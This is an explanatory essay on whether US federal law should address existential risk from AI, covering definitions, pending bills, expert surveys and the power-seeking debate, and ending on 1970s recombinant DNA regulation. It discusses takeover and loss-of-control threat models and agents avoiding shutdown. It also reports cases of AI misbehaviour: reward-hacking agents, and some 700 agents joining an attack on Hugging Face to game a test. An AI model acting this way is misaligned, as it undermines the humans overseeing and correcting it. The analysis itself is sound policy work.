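# Should federal law address existential risk from AI when experts disagree about it?

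## Existential risk and how Congress could legislate on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Some researchers and company executives take the risk seriously enough to ask for laws against it. Others think it is very unlikely, or too vague to legislate on. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI safety. Members of Congress who want one have proposed bills that treat this risk very differently. One would set up a testing programme, and another would ban a whole class of AI system. Whether Congress should act before the experts agree depends a good deal on which kind of law it is considering.

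### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which applies the term to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a badly flawed form that nobody can repair, or reaches it and later permanently ruins its prospects. If AI systems ran every government and economy and people could never take back control, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition even if nobody died.

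Congress has used a narrower definition. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition excludes permanent disempowerment. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason to reject extinction alone as a definition. She argues that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be dying out early.

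A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that shows how this differs from an existential risk. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people (a catastrophe), and a nuclear war that kills everyone (an existential catastrophe). He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

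Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length lie ahead. Reducing the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation. People who accept this reasoning need only a tiny probability of extinction to justify action. But the same reasoning would justify almost any measure against almost any imagined existential threat, which is one reason legislators might want a firmer basis for acting.

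Legal thresholds for "catastrophic" vary, and they are far below the scale of Parfit's war. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of a House bill from July 2026, the bill applies the term to harms that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The 2022 Act, by contrast, uses "global catastrophic risk" only for events that would harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

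A speculative risk is one with no record of past occurrences from which to estimate its frequency. An AI takeover is speculative in this sense, unlike an asteroid impact, whose frequency scientists can estimate from the record of earlier impacts. A speculative risk may still be real, and Bostrom insists that a probability can be hard to quantify without being negligible, though he concedes that estimates of total existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment".

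He also argues that a very low estimate of risk may be too low because the analysis behind it could be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the scientists' estimate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones for AI, so the argument is more useful for undermining confident reassurance than for estimating the risk.

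Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The term applies regardless of how many people the system harms. One example would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that copied itself to outside computers and kept running after engineers tried to shut it down.

Beyond that core, definitions of loss of control differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and concentrates on systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts "passively ceding control", in which people hand over decisions without any system resisting them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed the literature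 in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) and found no agreed meaning. They propose classifying events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. Their scheme has three degrees: "deviation" for incidents that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for outcomes as permanent as extinction.

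Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote a very broad definition of loss of control into their 2025 bill, S. 2938. The definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, is a list of alternatives, one of which is an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that could include a chatbot that answers questions its makers wanted it to refuse, so small cases presumably happen every day. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the capabilities of existing systems below the level that would enable loss of control.

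One event can carry several of these labels. If an AI agent got into a power grid's control systems and locked the operators out for three weeks, during which two hundred people died, that would be a bounded loss of control and also catastrophic under the House bill's numerical thresholds. The risk would be speculative before the event and have one recorded case afterwards. The event would not be existential, but it would become so if the same agent held every grid and nobody ever regained control. Drafters have to allow for such overlaps. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists loss of control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised as separate items under "critical safety incident", so this blackout could qualify under both.

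### The parts of a federal bill

Many bills open with findings or a statement of purposes, in which Congress records what it believes and why it is legislating. According to the bill-summary site Congress Docket, one purpose of S. 2938 is to give Congress empirical data for federal oversight of AI. Judges sometimes consult these passages when later wording is unclear, but the passages impose no requirements, so Congress could declare in its findings that AI may end the human race without obliging AI companies to change anything.

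Definitions have force only where a later section uses the defined term. They too can mention a disputed risk without imposing a duty, although they determine how far any duty that uses the term reaches. Under S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Congress, an "adverse AI incident" may involve a loss-of-control scenario, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties". A senator who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still be concerned about the other risks in the definition. A law can also impose strict duties on companies without using the word "existential".

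A statutory trigger is the condition that must be met before a duty or government power applies. Some triggers are compute thresholds, which depend only on how much calculation went into building a system. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Applying it does not require anyone to decide whether AI could kill everyone. Other triggers depend on an event, such as a reportable accident. A third kind depends on an official's judgement, so Congress leaves that official to assess a risk that experts dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

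Besides defining a trigger, a law must set duties for companies or agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days.

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so a bill must also delegate authority, whether broad or narrow. Under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is much broader, with a hearing and judicial review as the check.

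Whether a large company takes a law seriously depends on the penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to Rep. Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The shutdown bill would set a maximum penalty of $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports.

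Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which also prevents states from going further. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would still let states protect consumers and minors. For a speculative risk, a preemption clause can matter as much as the duties a law imposes, because a weak federal law with a ceiling could leave the country less protected than before.

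A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless Congress renews it. The programme in S. 2938 would lapse after seven years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Such a clause suits a disputed risk fairly well because it makes Congress look at the evidence again, but a programme can also lapse because Congress neglects to renew it.

### Five things a law can do about the risk

With these parts Congress can build at least five kinds of response to existential risk from AI.

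1. It can leave the risk out and legislate on other harms. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework of this kind. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI.
2. It can order a study. The 2022 Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. Its examples of threats include "emerging technologies", and AI does not appear by name.
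3. It can order measurement, which means testing the systems themselves to produce evidence that does not yet exist. S. 2938 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start an evaluation programme.
4. It can regulate a measurable substitute, such as mass casualties or a sum of damage. The FRONTIER Act takes this route.
5. It can prohibit the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though bills define it differently.

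The White House framework, one enacted law and three pending bills together cover all five options. The options are listed roughly from least to most intrusive, but not by how much a legislator must believe about existential risk to support them. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy may vote for the fourth option more readily than for the third, because a rule about 50 casualties makes sense even if AI could never cause extinction. But that rule ignores Parfit's distinction. It applies equally to 51 deaths and to the death of everyone, and precautions good enough to prevent 51 deaths may do little to prevent extinction.

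A ban depends more on definitions than the other options do. If the drafters define superintelligence badly, they will prohibit ordinary products or fail to cover the dangerous one, and no later provision can correct the mistake. A proposal can also combine options. Crowell & Moring describes the Sanders–Casar bill as a ban on releasing superintelligence together with a pause on advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

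### Congress in December 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, their first full control since 2023 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new majorities take over in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

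AI played a part in the election result, but it is unclear how much of that was due to concern about catastrophe. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres the same day, so concern about electricity bills may explain a good part of the response. A September AP-NORC poll, which is slightly more relevant, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

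President Donald Trump opposes binding limits on the industry. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, and AP reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. On the November figures, the Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 senators to reach a final vote under the Senate's present rules, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

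The Democrats have not settled on a bill either, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation and no agreement on preempting state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Representative Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, hopes to pass his shutdown bill in the weeks before the new Congress begins.

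Responsibility is just as scattered. The three bills that would create new powers over frontier systems or set up tests of them each give the work to a different department: Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

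## What experts disagree about

Experts can disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, what would cause it, how soon it could happen, and whether the behaviour of today's systems is evidence for it. These questions are partly independent, so one researcher may expect superhuman AI by 2028 and think it will be easy to control, while another thinks nobody could control it but does not expect it this century. Most surveys ask for a single probability, so the answers mix all four questions.

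### How likely a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In its October 2023 survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues gave predictions. One question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) counts 1,321 answers to it, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

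AI Impacts published the newest large survey of researchers, its fourth, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. The article reports 1,489 answers and says that about a tenth of the people contacted took part. The median has doubled since 2023, but this probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers.

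Most researchers don't put the chance at around one in ten, even though the median estimate is 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles for a December 2024 survey, evidently the one that produced this median. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania also describes expert estimates from 2022 of the chance of extinction by 2100. These ranged from 0.1% to 100% and were about evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts chose a figure between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%.

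### Samples and wording

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. It isn't clear which group is more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions with much nearer deadlines, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in the preprint of their paper on the 2023 survey that this does not make them expert forecasters. The tournament figures may be lower than those from AI Impacts partly because they cover only extinction, while AI Impacts also counts permanent disempowerment.

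Researchers who fear AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the effect if they were three times as likely to respond. If 180 of 1,000 researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and 30% of them reply along with 10% of the other 820, the survey collects 54 worried answers and 82 others. Worried researchers then make up about 40% of the sample but only 18% of the field. Christiano, who rounded the true share to 20%, thought this would be a significant revision of the results, though about one researcher in five would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers common objections to her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate her work.

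The wording of survey questions also matters. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how good or bad human-level AI would be, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. When it asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, 41.2% to 51.4% gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Scientific American reports the objection that raising extinction in the question already promotes the idea. The 2023 figures are consistent with such an effect, but a shift of 3 to 13 percentage points could not account for most of the concern.

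Some experts decline to give a number, so a median leaves them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Some thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg, so the results of a small survey can depend heavily on which departments the organisers contact.

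Asking chatbots as well as experts doesn't solve these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. According to the paper, the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes the published surveys.

A forecast of AI risk can also depend on what the forecaster expects governments to do. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists presumably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low risk estimates would be a poor argument against restrictions.

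### What would cause it

Experts describe three main routes to catastrophe. AI systems could be misaligned, with goals that differ from what people want, and escape control. People could misuse capable systems, for instance to make biological weapons. People could also passively cede control to AI over time. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable, warns that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

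Laws that address one route to catastrophe may do little about the others. A law requiring an off switch might let people stop a runaway system, but it would not stop a terrorist whose AI does what he asks. The switch might also be useless if the economy could no longer function without AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a wider range of dangers using a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing other people's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. They thought five would still exceed 10% with practical countermeasures: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation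 of power.

These results sound more alarming than those of the extinction surveys, but the study used a much lower threshold. It counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The study is better evidence of experts' worry about several routes at once than of how likely any of them is to end in extinction.

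Some routes to existential catastrophe are political. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2026 panel, says experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress were rapid. That would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent.

### The power-seeking argument

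The best-known argument for expecting misaligned AI to be so dangerous is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built it into an argument in six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out before attacking it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

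1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

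In Carlsmith's version, the probability of each step is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold, so the overall probability is the product of all six. Giving every step a 95% chance results in 74% overall, while 80% results in 26% and 50% in under 2%. These inputs are invented, but they show how fairly moderate differences over each step could produce much of the spread in the surveys.

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that steps 3 and 4 rest on a much stronger claim than their defenders have established. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals, since agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does pursue some power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently, just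 as most people want money but very few want to rule the world.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the argument on a mathematical footing. Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

This formula defines power as an agent's ability to get whatever it turns out to want. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards compared with earlier ones. V\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is an average over the different sets of rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still gain, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

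Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most sets of rewards, and that moving towards those states tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the state with more options is better at least as often as it is worse. In a simplified case, an agent can settle in one of three states: switched off, room A or room B. The states are worth one, two and three points in some order, and being switched off is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms, it would be worth the most in 1% of the orders. Under most possible goals, the agent therefore does better by avoiding being switched off.

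Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown does not amount to disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

He also shows that the counting method can produce odd results. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland, so engineers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was already a bad guide to its behaviour.

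His third objection is that the number of bad options is weak evidence of whether an agent will choose one. For example, a man who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to the list does not make him less likely to help her across.

Experiments also provide evidence for misalignment. In one test, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained in an environment full of keys, learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad accepts these results but notes that many come from very simple systems. He argues that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible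 moral reasons.

Thorstad's case against the theorem is persuasive, but his conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model's account of what it would do may not match its behaviour. He acknowledges that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them. A system could also understand a moral rule without caring about it.

The best reply to Thorstad is probably that Carlsmith's fourth step requires only some misaligned systems to seek power, while Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would. If companies run millions of agents, a rare fault could be enough to make some of them seek power. Failures are also no longer confined to simple systems. Smartmania reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and game it. Still, seeking a better score is very different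 from seeking permanent control of humanity, and defenders of the argument have yet to show how often the first would lead to the second.

Even if Thorstad is entirely right, his objection removes only one reason for concern. It does not apply to people misusing AI or voluntarily handing control to it.

### How soon it could happen

People who estimate the risk often have different time periods in mind, so it makes little sense to average their numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from researchers at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within the next decade is above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation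 or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates also come from people who chose to speak. Irving gave his in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that admits its sample is unrepresentative and includes too many safety staff, according to Smartmania. Christiano has also spoken of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

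Other experts have thought the subject premature. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. Field warns that results in this area go out of date within a few years, so his own may already be outdated.

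Small changes in a question's wording can also change experts' forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when all human labour would be automated. The researchers asked about labour gave much later dates, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some may have assumed that firms would take time to adopt the machines, or that laws would stop them from doing so.

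Very short timelines usually depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still disagree about whether one is coming. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a September 2026 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. It also includes a November update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, with the more confident title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

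Some of the capabilities needed for an intelligence explosion already exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that results like these do not by themselves show that general intelligence has begun to accelerate on its own. An explosion would require each round of improvement to make the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

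### Whether today's systems are evidence

Experts often draw different conclusions from the same event. In 2026, for example, Anthropic chose not to make its Mythos model generally available. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI models took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions argued that a company's voluntary restraint was a substitute for government action.

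The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put existing systems below the level of capability that would enable loss of control. Sceptics can find this reassuring, but someone who expects rapid progress will treat it as a description of February 2026 that may reveal little about systems two years later.

Experts also disagree about what history shows. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, so people will find ways to manage dangerous AI too. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from an ordinary computer attack but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy has a point, because people can only study disasters that humanity survived. This weakens LeCun's evidence but doesn't show that AI will be the exception.

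### Where the disagreement comes from

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments from their separate appearances on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used a group of language models to break down guests' statements about AI risk into individual premises, covering 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. For those pairs, Koçak and colleagues looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

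| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Speakers talked most about present facts but disagreed about them roughly half as often as one would expect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Across the podcast, the most common pessimistic scenario was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and some added that AI lacks dangerous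 drives because people design it.

A single podcast is a narrow source, and its guests include investors and executives as well as scientists. People in a friendly interview may also leave their values unstated, although the method tries to fill in unspoken premises. But Koçak and colleagues point to a separate project in which experts from opposing sides worked together for months. That project reached the same diagnosis, and the two sides' views converged little. Further evidence can narrow a dispute about causes and forecasts, but nobody can test by experiment whether humanity would recover from losing control.

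Field looked for the causes of the disagreement in people's beliefs and training, and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Because these beliefs go together, knowing whether someone thinks people can always switch AI off helps predict whether they want AGI soon.

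The tool group also knew less about AI safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match his table.) Field concludes that researchers should explain the basic concepts better. That might help, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. His sample cannot settle this because only about 9% of respondents, perhaps ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship he belonged to.

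### What the experts agree on

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI has no established process for working out what its scientists agree on. Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, argue until they agree or record their dissent, and use standard terms for fixed ranges of probability. Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well but was not set up to form a consensus. A United Nations panel on AI has existed since late 2025, though he thought its role too unclear to rely on. For now, people have to use surveys and arguments to work out what experts agree on.

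Almost nobody in these disputes says that current methods reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intended. Even Thorstad has "no doubt" that some misaligned goals may arise and escape detection, and denies only that anyone has shown they would lead to a takeover. The Delphi panel assigned most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose systems, rather than to users. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, so unease extends beyond safety specialists.

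Field's results suggest how experts can agree in this way even though their probability estimates vary so widely. Of his respondents, 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, yet 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. On a scale from 1 to 5, engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57 for the first statement and 3.71 for the second.

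## Earlier hazards that scientists disputed: recombinant DNA, ozone and benzene

In the 1970s, scientists disagreed about whether gene splicing could start an epidemic, whether spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, and how much benzene workers could safely breathe. Congress considered about a dozen bills on gene splicing and passed none. It told a regulator to act on ozone before scientists had observed any damage. For benzene, a general workplace safety law already existed, and the Supreme Court had to decide how much evidence the regulator needed to act under that law.

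### The moratorium on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, splice the pieces together and put the result into bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that a microbiologist telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

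In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee could cite no accident, but it wanted scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there was a way to stop the new molecules from spreading.

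About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Working groups tried to sort experiments by danger and match each class to a level of containment, but they had little data. Fredrickson points out that the experiments they wanted to forbid were the ones that could have shown whether the danger was real. James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium, now called for an end to it, and another organiser, Maxine Singer, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained legal liability and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write the rules for DNA research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep some experiments off limits. Four or five people voted against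 the final statement.

NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes four levels of laboratory, from basic ones for organisms scientists considered harmless to ones with airlocks and protective clothing. The guidelines were not law. Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that they at first applied only to research NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply.

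### Why Congress passed nothing

The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would eventually legislate on recombinant DNA, though the law's reach and strictness were still open questions. Some bills proposed a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment, and others proposed licences for laboratories. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 bills between 1976 and 1978, with fines of $1,000 to $50,000 and in some cases prison. Two of the bills, Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 and the House bill H.R. 11192, made it through committee, but neither reached a vote in the full chamber.

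Accounts differ on why the bills failed. One reason is that scientists changed their minds. While the bills were pending, the journalist Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who had first raised the alarm now thought the research was entirely safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions. In 1973, participants at a Gordon Conference, an annual scientific meeting, had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Four years later, 137 delegates to a Gordon Conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason magazine article hostile to regulation.

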